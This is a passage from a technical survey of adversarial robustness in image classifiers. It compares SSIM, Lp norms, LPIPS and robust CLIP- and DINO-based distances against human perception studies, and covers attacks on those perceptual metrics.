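Examples from Sharif and colleagues show that SSIM can be high when an image's subject changes and low when it doesn't. Two pictures of different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, and swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig leaves an SSIM of 0.95. Adding noise to the same two originals gives lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, although the subject stays the same. A slightly rotated and shifted horse scores only 0.36 against its original. However, Sharif and colleagues describe their analysis of SSIM as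 preliminary and did not attack a classifier under an SSIM limit.

Their user studies even provide some evidence for SSIM. At an L2 distance of 6, participants recognised 89% of the photographs made with a high SSIM and 57% of those with a low SSIM. SSIM therefore reflected some differences in recognisability that L2 did not.

The phrase "simple adversarial examples" fits the rotations and shifts, which came from earlier work, but the images that misled people took hand-editing or a specially designed search. Sharif and colleagues also argue that training on such images could teach a network labels that people would reject. Their study involved no training, so it supports this warning about robust training only indirectly.

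For the same reasons, combining several distances may not help. If an image must stay within every limit, the set leaves out harmless changes that exceed even one of them. If staying within one limit is enough, a damaging change gets into the set whenever it is within any of the limits.

### How robustness can cause errors

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the true label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the model's answer stays the same.

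Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this work. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the label people give. If the model classifies $x$ correctly, an invariance example $x'$ satisfies

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

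People must also see some other class in $x'$, so an unrecognisable image doesn't count.

Suppose a digit classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. It resists most L-infinity noise, because few changes push a pixel across the threshold. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.49 that turn a 1 into a 4. People see the 4, while the rounded image is unchanged.

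Tramèr and colleagues' general argument uses $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest change that moves $x$ into another class. Suppose a harmless change to the same image, such as a slight rotation, is larger than this. A model can then be robust within a radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ and still fail on the harmless change. If the radius is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a robust model must give the original label to an image that people now label differently, so greater robustness at that radius means more errors of this kind.

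A distance avoids this problem only if images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. A distance that only has to identify invisible changes is less demanding, since constructing it doesn't require determining which visible changes preserve the label.

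### Human labels for altered digits

To produce invariance examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues start with an MNIST digit, then slightly rotate and shift training images of other digits to find the closest match. They then change the original towards that image, within the distance limit. For L0, they also group the changed pixels into clusters and try using only some of them, to remove changes that aren't needed to form the new digit.

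Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, altering an average of 25.9 pixels in those 55. The automated L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% of images at a radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand at the same radii, the success rates were 26% and 88%.

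The next table covers only images where the label people most often chose had changed. It shows how often three networks' predictions matched the new label.

| Automated attack | Ordinary training | Trained against L-infinity, radius 0.3 | Trained against L2, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

Only the 0% figure covers changes within the limit the network was trained on, and it comes from a fairly small number of images. The ordinary network also missed most of the label changes at 0.3, so robust training worsened an existing weakness.

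Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks with L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed less often with people on the altered digits. They report that even a radius below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended one.

A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't prevent these errors. One network came with a correct proof of at least 87% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, but the proof assumes that the labels stay the same. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-edited examples, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

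A toy problem shows how such a network can still be accurate on ordinary test data. Suppose the class is determined by the sign of one number, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, 1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but in a tidied-up dataset its sign nearly always matches the first number's. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on that dataset and withstands changes of up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first number, and therefore the class, without affecting the classifier's answer. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels may work like the second number, because it helps predict whether a digit is an 8.

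Networks trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well as noise agreed with people more often, but they still did worse than an undefended network when the noise radius was large.

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood sizeable changes. They cited earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat photograph look like a shower curtain print, and they expected the same trade-off on natural images once networks became robust enough.

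### Goodfellow's comparison of four distances

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared the distance between different MNIST digits with the distance between a digit and a noisy copy of itself. For each distance measure, he looked for the closest pair of different digits. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
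| 3 and 7, closest under L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest under L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest under L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest under L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and a noisy copy of it | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L0, L1 and L2, the closest pair of different digits is closer together than the 4 and its noisy copy. Only under L-infinity are the 4 and its noisy copy closer. Goodfellow explains that an L-infinity limit prevents an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels and fully drawing or erasing a stroke. He mainly wanted to discourage the use of L2, and notes that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

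However, distances between existing digits can make a radius look safer than it is. The 4 and the 9 are 0.76 apart, so the image halfway between them is within 0.38 of both, and no classifier can be robust around both at a radius of 0.4. This conflict disappears at a radius of 0.3, but people still changed their label for 21 of the 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered automatically.

### Human errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

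Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual CIFAR-10 radius. They trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. The team members also labelled the unattacked versions.

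Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would be 90.46% accurate on the whole attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label every attacked image the network got right. This means the raters were right on about 64% of the other 2,629 images. GPT-4 was right on 44.12%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's errors and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

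When people and the network agree that an image now belongs to a new class, the benchmark still counts the network's answer as an error, so a network would have to disagree with people to score higher on these images. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

They had also extrapolated how accuracy under attack grows with network size, training data and data quality. The extrapolated accuracy levelled off near 90%, close to the estimated accuracy of people.

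The human study used only three people, all from the research team. They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies they also mislabelled at least a tenth of the originals. Some images may therefore have been hard to recognise before the attack. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to mislead people might have damaged more images. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may differ for other networks.

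### Too narrow and too wide at once

Słowik and Bottou warn that a perturbation set can be too narrow or too broad. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 8/255 is too narrow because it excludes a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge, and too broad because it allows changes that left 727 test images unrecognisable or misleading to most raters.

Such damaging changes can dominate the worst case, which is why Słowik and Bottou call for calibration constants when the set is broad. Suppose only 36% of people still see a horse in an altered photograph. A classifier that gives "horse" a probability of 36% matches their judgement and has a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. Reducing that loss through adversarial training pushes the network to be more confident than people are. With a calibration constant of about 1.0 for this image, the loss would count as acceptable.

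Setting such constants would require people to judge each altered image. Bartoldson and colleagues collected labels for 2,629 images altered to attack one trained network, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 creates 50,000 new images in every pass through the data.

### A separate radius for each image

Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a different limit for each image, since a change that ruins one photograph may be harmless in another. They add that this needs a reliable automatic method, because otherwise people would have to check every image.

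Giving each image its own radius would help when the allowed set is too wide. If a digit needs 25 changed pixels to become another digit, an L0 limit of 24 preserves its label, and a digit that is harder to transform can have a higher limit. But that limit also excludes a small shift of the whole digit that changes more than 24 pixels. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues already concerns a single image with its own $\varepsilon^*(x)$, so it still applies when the radius is set separately for each image. Whether an image keeps its meaning depends on which pixels change and how, as well as by how much.

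### Measuring movement towards other classes

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, CVPR 2025) proposes a measure called projected displacement, which takes direction into account. It scores a change by how far it moves an image towards images of other classes.

In its ideal form, the measure divides the movement in each direction by the distance at which the label changes. A score below 1 then means that the image has not moved far enough in any direction to reach another class. Nobody knows these distances, so Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 training images from each other class and assume that the label changes halfway to each of them. For an original $x$ and a change $\delta$, the score is

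$$d_{PD}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde x} \frac{2\,\max\big(\delta \cdot (\tilde x - x),\, 0\big)}{\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2},$$

where $\tilde x$ ranges over the chosen images.

Suppose each image has only two values, the original is at $(0, 0)$, and the only image of another class is at $(4, 0)$. A change of $(1, 0)$ scores 0.5 and a change of $(2, 0)$ scores 1. Changes of $(0, 3)$ and $(-3, 0)$ both score 0, because neither moves the image towards the other class.

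The allowed set differs from image to image but is always convex, so attacks can project onto it. The measure needs no pretrained network. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all had an L-infinity distance of 240/255. On this measure, replacing the subject scored 3.16, adding noise scored 0.82 and increasing colour saturation scored 0.38. Motion blur scored 1.30, so a limit of 1 would exclude it even though the fruit was still recognisable.

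Muthukumar and colleagues compared 150 common distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, with changes that turned one ImageNet photograph into another from a different class. With projected displacement, they could set a limit that accepted most of the distortions and rejected the changes of class, but they could not do this with L-infinity.

Replacing only the object in a photograph is harder to detect than replacing the whole photograph. Suppose the object takes up a tenth of the picture, and an attacker replaces it with the matching part of a training image $\tilde x$ from another class. If the two photographs differ about equally everywhere, this change scores roughly $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ relative to $\tilde x$, so it may pass as safe even though the label has changed. One variant of the measure counts only the pixels that belong to the object. In the paper's example, a change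 to the foreground scored 0.68 under the standard measure and 1.78 under this variant.

Muthukumar and colleagues included no human participants in their evaluation and assumed that the common distortions were safe, though they note that the most severe weather effects remove much of the image's content.

They also tested robust ImageNet networks on changes that met both an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and a limit on projected displacement. Adding the displacement limit raised accuracy from 25% to 32% for one network and from 4% to 17% for another. The 32% and 17% figures may be too high, because the attack searched under L-infinity and then projected its result onto the smaller set. The experiments used the measure only in testing, so they don't show whether training with it would make a classifier more robust.

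### Small norm balls as a necessary test

Another reply is that a classifier should pass a test within a small norm ball even if passing doesn't prove that it is robust in general. If no allowed change alters the true label, every error within the ball is a real fault in the classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness within norm balls a useful benchmark task, although their attacks show its limits.

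Goodfellow describes norm-ball tests as a tool for basic research, not a model of real attacks. He recommends the largest radius that preserves the class, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible. He had hoped a simple method would do well both within the norm ball and on inputs that are hard to test. But by 2018, the best results came from training directly for the test, and those defences did not work outside the ball.

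The defence holds for most errors at 8/255, but not for all. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 1,902 of the 2,629 errors in their study were on valid images. The network therefore failed on 19% of the test set even though at least some raters could still recognise the object in those images. A good classifier doesn't need a perfect score, because that would require giving the 727 invalid images their original labels too. These invalid images put a ceiling on the score a good classifier can be expected to reach, and they distort comparisons more as networks approach it.

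Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects to limiting the size of changes, because an attacker may have no reason to hide them if nobody is watching, as when a system checks millions of faces automatically. Borji would allow any change that preserves the true label and measure how accuracy falls as the changes grow. This would remove the need for a distance to define which changes are allowed, but someone would still have to determine the true label of each changed image.

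## Do distances computed by neural networks match human vision better?

Distances computed by neural networks match human judgments of similarity better than L2 or SSIM do, at least for ordinary distortions such as blur and noise. The most widely used is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Training a classifier against attacks bounded by LPIPS distance makes it more robust to several kinds of attack, including kinds not used in training. However, because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, attackers can fool it much as they fool a classifier.

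### How LPIPS works

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on networks that already existed for other tasks, mostly recognising objects in photographs. Each layer of such a network divides the picture into a grid and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position. Each number measures how strongly one pattern, such as an edge or a texture, is present there. LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

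1. Run both images through the network and keep the activations from several layers.
2. Scale the list at each position to an L2 length of 1.
3. Subtract one image's scaled lists from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average the result over the positions in each layer, and add up the layers.

As a formula,

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}) \big\|_2^2,$$

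where layer $l$ has $H_l \times W_l$ positions, $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}$ are the scaled lists of the two images at position $(i, j)$, and $w_l$ contains the weights. Laidlaw and colleagues set every weight to 1 and take the square root of the total. Their version is therefore an ordinary L2 distance between two long lists of activations.

Suppose a layer has four positions and computes two activations at each. At one position, the activations are $(3, 4)$ for the original image and $(4, 3)$ for the changed one. Scaling gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the squared differences add up to 0.08. If the other three positions match, the layer contributes $0.08/4 = 0.02$. With no other layers, the distance as defined by Laidlaw and colleagues would be $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$. If the changed image had activations of $(6, 8)$ instead, the distance would be 0, because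 scaling removes the overall strength of the response.

LPIPS usually uses activations from five layers of AlexNet. These activations are never negative, so two scaled lists are at most $\sqrt 2$ apart, and the distance across all five layers cannot exceed $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The radii in the experiments below range from 0.25 to 1.

### The human judgements behind LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called BAPPS from 484,000 judgements they collected from people online. For each judgement, a participant spent about three seconds looking at a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and choosing the version closer to the original. Some distortions were traditional ones such as blur, noise, shifts and compression. Others came from neural networks or from real programs, such as those that colour old photographs or sharpen video.

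They used these choices to fit the weights in step 3. For the VGG network, this meant fitting 1,472 weights and leaving the network itself unchanged.

An algorithm's score on a comparison is the share of participants who made the same choice. If four out of five people prefer one version, an algorithm that also picks it scores 80%. A randomly chosen person would score $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ on average. The table gives average scores over six test sets, for networks without fitted weights. FSIM is a hand-designed measure that compares features such as edges.

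| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet | 68.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 68.6% |
| VGG | 67.0% |
| FSIM | 63.8% |
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| Guessing | 50% |

AlexNet covers about 79% of the gap between how well guessing and another person predict human judgements, compared with 55% for L2. Networks trained on unlabelled images did about as well as those trained to classify, but networks with random weights did much worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on human judgements, it improved on the distortions in its training data but got worse on the output of real programs.

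They suggest that a network that recognises things well also models perceived similarity well. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a later finding that better classifiers can give worse perceptual distances, and questions whether a distance needs deep features.

### Do people notice what LPIPS measures?

None of the distortions in BAPPS was designed to fool a classifier, so Laidlaw and colleagues ran a separate study with adversarial examples for ImageNet-100. Participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second photograph for one second, then said whether the two photographs were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three limits each and collected about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs. (The paper also mentions about 1,000 annotations for each attack and limit, which would make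 21,000.) Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline error rate.

The table shows how often they called an original and its adversarial version different. The last two attacks search within an LPIPS limit.

| Attack and limits | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
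| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (warping) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (recolouring) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack (same limits) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then computed the average LPIPS distance for each attack and limit, and compared it with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet. They plot the correlations for L2 and SSIM but don't state them in the text. They do report that even an untrained network matched human judgments better than L2 did.

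The correlation is between averages over whole groups of pairs, so it is little evidence about individual images. LPIPS could rank the attacks correctly and still be a poor measure of which of two warped photographs looks more distorted. An LPIPS limit also does not fix how visible a change is. At the same limit of 0.5, people noticed the changes from one of the two perceptual attacks three times as often as those from the other. All of these attacks searched for images that fool a classifier, not for images that look very different from the original while LPIPS stays small.

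The study also provides some of the missing evidence about the standard L-infinity radii. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet radius, people reported changes only slightly more often than they did for identical pairs. At 8/255, they noticed 39% of the changes. However, the study used full-sized photographs, and 8/255 is mostly used for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

### Two attacks under an LPIPS limit

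Both perceptual attacks search for a change that raises the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one while keeping the LPIPS distance within $\varepsilon$. This search is harder than under L2 or L-infinity, because neither the best small step nor the projection has a simple formula.

Perceptual PGD follows the usual pattern of stepping and projecting. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change $\delta$ in the image into the resulting change $J\delta$ in the scaled activations. The best step of LPIPS length $\eta$ solves

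$$\max_\delta \; g \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta,$$

and its direction is $(J^\top J)^{-1} g$.

Suppose an image has only two values, and the activations react ten times as strongly to the first as to the second. If both values affect the classifier equally, so that $g = (1, 1)$, the step points along $(0.01, 1)$. The attack therefore changes almost only the second value, which has little effect on the distance.

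For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ has about 23 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid computing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of the matrix with a few vectors. After each step, they use an approximate search to bring the image back within the limit, because the set of allowed images is not convex.

The Lagrangian perceptual attack replaces the limit with a penalty and maximizes

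$$\text{margin}(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big),$$

where the margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero inside the limit. If the search ends outside, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and tries again, and it finishes with a projection if needed.

The Lagrangian attack is much stronger than perceptual PGD. On one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network, accuracy was 28.7% under perceptual PGD and 2.4% under the Lagrangian attack. With a cruder projection, the figures were 45.2% and 4.2%. Part of a network's apparent robustness under LPIPS can therefore come from an attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

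### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training uses Mądry and colleagues' formula with LPIPS as the distance. To save time, it uses a shortened Lagrangian attack that raises $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule and skips the final projection. This attack takes only slightly longer than ordinary PGD. The LPIPS distance can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training.

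The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Union accuracy covers the L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks, which the networks were not trained on. The last column shows accuracy under the Lagrangian attack with an AlexNet-based limit of 0.5.

| LPIPS network and training radius | Unchanged images | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
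| The classifier itself, 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| AlexNet, 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 71.5 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| AlexNet, 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The network with the best union accuracy, 27.8%, has a clean accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. The network that uses itself to compute LPIPS has a union accuracy of 21.9%, barely above the 21.4% from training on the worst of all four attacks, but it trained in a quarter of the time.

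On ImageNet-100, where the union also includes the JPEG attack, the improvement was larger. Perceptual training gave 32.5% union accuracy, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. Clean accuracy was 72.6%, slightly below the L2 network's 75.3%.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that warping, recolouring and noise that people find about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different $L_p$ distances. One moderate LPIPS radius can therefore cover all of them, whereas an $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ radius would have to be very large.

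The results are sensitive to the radius. The training attack skips the projection, so it sometimes exceeds the stated limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the projection, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the radius from 0.5 to 0.4 without the projection had much the same effect. A wider range of changes also explains why the AlexNet-based network resisted warping better than a network trained on warping alone (64.5% against 53.9%). Doubling the usual warping limit during training raised the warping-only network's figure to 76.1%.

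Perceptual training is still weak against attacks measured by its own kind of distance. The Lagrangian attack reduced the most robust network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-10 network had trained with a radius of 1.0, nominally twice the limit in this test. All these networks date from 2020, use the medium-sized ResNet-50 design and learned only from the original training images, so perceptual training could probably achieve better figures today.

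### Fooling the distance itself

A year before perceptual training appeared, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, had shown that LPIPS can fail in both directions. Their first attack looks for an image that people find very different from the original but that LPIPS places close to it. It starts with a photograph $a$ and moves it as near as possible, in L2, to an unrelated photograph $b$:

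$$\min_x \|x - b\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a, x) \le \varepsilon.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to the LPIPS distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. On 30 photographs, the attack moved images about 16 times as far from the original as the noise had, without exceeding that LPIPS distance. The attacked images looked very different from the originals.

The second attack makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible while keeping the L2 change small. The distance rose to 3.12 times the average distance between two different photographs in the dataset with VGG, and to 1.74 times with SqueezeNet. The changed images still looked almost the same as the originals.

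For robust training, the first failure makes the perturbation set too broad and the second makes it too narrow.

Kettunen and colleagues traced both failures to LPIPS rising steeply for small changes in some directions and hardly at all in others. They estimated the ratio between the steepest and shallowest rises at about 112 million. For small changes, the original LPIPS formula grows with the square of the change, so a change in the weakest direction can be about $\sqrt{112{,}000{,}000} \approx 10{,}600$ times as large as one in the strongest direction and still have the same distance. Perceptual PGD's steps tend to follow these weak directions.

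In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested more distances on 12,227 comparisons from BAPPS on which all five participants had agreed. They attacked the version that the distance rated closer to the original, and the attack succeeded if the distance then rated the other version closer. PGD could change each value by at most about 3.8/255, a limit they chose by looking at the images. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all comparisons on which the distance agreed with people both before and after the attack. DISTS is a network-based distance designed to tolerate small shifts and differences in texture.

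| Distance | Agreed with people before the attack | Correct judgements reversed by PGD | Agreed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 60.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 37.5% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 20.4% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 10.5% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72.4% |

LPIPS matches human judgements far better than L2 on images that have not been attacked, but far worse under attack. L2 holds up well partly because tiny changes to the pixels can alter the L2 distance only slightly. DISTS, which is also computed by a neural network, agrees with people and resists this attack, but it is not robust in general, since changing a single pixel reversed 67% of its correct judgements, compared with 18% for SSIM.

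Attacks on a classifier can also distort LPIPS distances, even when they don't target LPIPS. appliedAI attacked a VGG classifier with L-infinity PGD, then added the same patterns to other photographs for comparison, where they rarely caused an error. LPIPS with VGG gave clearly higher distances for the successful attacks, although the two sets of images looked similar. With AlexNet, the difference almost disappeared. But attacks limited by the Wasserstein distance between images changed the scores with every network tested. appliedAI concluded that comparing attacks still requires surveying people.

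### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues proposed a repair called E-LPIPS. It applies the same random transformation to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages over many such transformations:

$$d_E(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_T\big[d(T(x), T(x'))\big].$$

The transformations shift, flip, shrink and darken the images and swap their colour channels. E-LPIPS also compares every layer, including the raw pixels, and randomly switches off 1% of the network's units.

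Averaging of this kind has failed to protect classifiers, but Kettunen and colleagues argue that a distance is harder to attack because the attacker must control all the activations, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing its final answer. Their attacks took the random transformations into account. Under the first attack, images moved 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy, down from about 16. Under the second, the distance reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, down from 3.12.

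E-LPIPS agrees with human judgments about as well as LPIPS does. It scored 69.16% on BAPPS, between 68.65% for LPIPS with VGG and 70.07% for LPIPS with SqueezeNet. Its main drawback is that computing a precise distance takes at least 300 evaluations.

But the protection is incomplete. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 warped images that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet and tested other distances on them. These images reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements but only 6% for LPIPS with VGG, the network on which E-LPIPS is based. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised the figures to 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. A version of LPIPS redesigned to tolerate small shifts did better. It agreed with people on 91% of these comparisons, and the combined attack reversed 13% of its correct judgements.

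### Adversarially trained and certified distances

Another repair trains the distance against attacks. Ghazanfari and colleagues did this in *R-LPIPS* (2023), using attacked versions of the BAPPS comparisons. They later introduced LipSim, which comes with a proof. It learns to imitate DreamSim, a distance that combines three large networks and is adjusted to human judgements, but its own network is 1-Lipschitz. This means that the output $\phi$ can never move further than the input:

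$$\|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

In the simplest case, the distance between two images is $\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$. Changing one image by an L2 distance of 0.1 can then change this distance by at most 0.1. Suppose image A is at distance 0.5 from a reference and image B is at distance 0.8. After an L2 change of 0.1 to the reference, A is at most 0.6 away and B is at least 0.7 away, so no such change can reverse their order.

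A proof of this kind shows only that small changes to an image cannot change the distance much. A network that gave every image the same output would also meet this condition, though it would place all images at distance 0 from one another. The proof therefore addresses Kettunen and colleagues' second attack but not their first, in which very different images appear close. The proof also uses L2 to define which changes are small.

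*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) finds that R-LPIPS and LipSim gain robustness but lose significant accuracy in matching human judgments on unattacked images. The loss is larger for LipSim, whose robustness is provable.

### Distances from robust CLIP and DINO networks

Croce and colleagues avoid this loss by starting from networks trained on very large image collections. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and DINO learns from pictures alone. Each turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two images count as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

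One of their training methods, FARE, needs no labels and no human judgements of similarity. It adjusts the network $\phi$ so that an attacked image keeps the embedding that the original network $\phi_0$ gave to the clean image:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|\phi_0(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the resulting distances made the same choice as people. NIGHTS contains synthetic images and tests similarity in pose, shape, colour and number of objects. BAPPS tests low-level distortions. The attacks changed the reference image by up to 4/255 under L-infinity.

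| Network | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| The same network after FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| The same network after FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

Robust training improves the networks' agreement with human judgments. On BAPPS, they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. The robust networks also held up against L2 attacks, which FARE had not used, scoring 70.6% and 73.2% on NIGHTS.

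But the distances do much worse under attack on BAPPS than on NIGHTS. Their accuracy on BAPPS is about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. BAPPS is more relevant to imperceptible changes because its comparisons use faint distortions of the same patch.

These distances also depend on the L-infinity limit that a perceptual distance was supposed to replace. This is less circular than it sounds, because the limit of 4/255 only has to capture some changes that people hardly notice. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants reported a difference in only 11% of pairs at that radius. The network can learn to ignore such changes even if the L-infinity ball doesn't completely describe human vision.

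Croce and colleagues also offer some evidence on the failure in which different images appear close. They started from a grey image and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. This produced noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable reconstruction of the photograph with robust CLIP. They showed this on examples but did not measure how often people would agree that the matched images look similar.

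### Robust features in work from 2026

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) uses a similar distance to explain a classifier's decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an input that would alter the classifier's answer, such as a change to facial features that would make it classify a face differently. Minimizing a distance to the original plus a classification loss can produce either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example, depending largely on the choice of distance.

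The distance proposed by Zaher and colleagues compares the activations of an adversarially trained network at several layers. For small changes to an image, it depends on $J^\top J$, as in perceptual PGD, except that $J$ comes from a robust network. They argue that distances computed from ordinary networks have the same adversarial weaknesses as the networks, so a search that uses such a distance can end in an image that is adversarial for both the classifier and the distance.

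To avoid this, Zaher and colleagues search for a path of images instead of a single image. The path starts at the original and ends at a real example of the target class, and an image generator produces the images in between. The method first adjusts these images to minimize the sum of squared distances between neighbours. It then moves the endpoint back towards the original as long as the classifier still assigns it to the target class. They report better results than earlier methods on three image datasets, and smooth transitions where ordinary feature distances led to ambiguous images.

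## Do classifiers that are robust under these distances see images as people do?

Training a classifier to be robust under L2 or L-infinity distance makes it respond to some of the same features as people. But even highly robust classifiers disagree with people about many images that people label consistently, and they often give high-confidence labels to images that look like noise.

### Current robust accuracy

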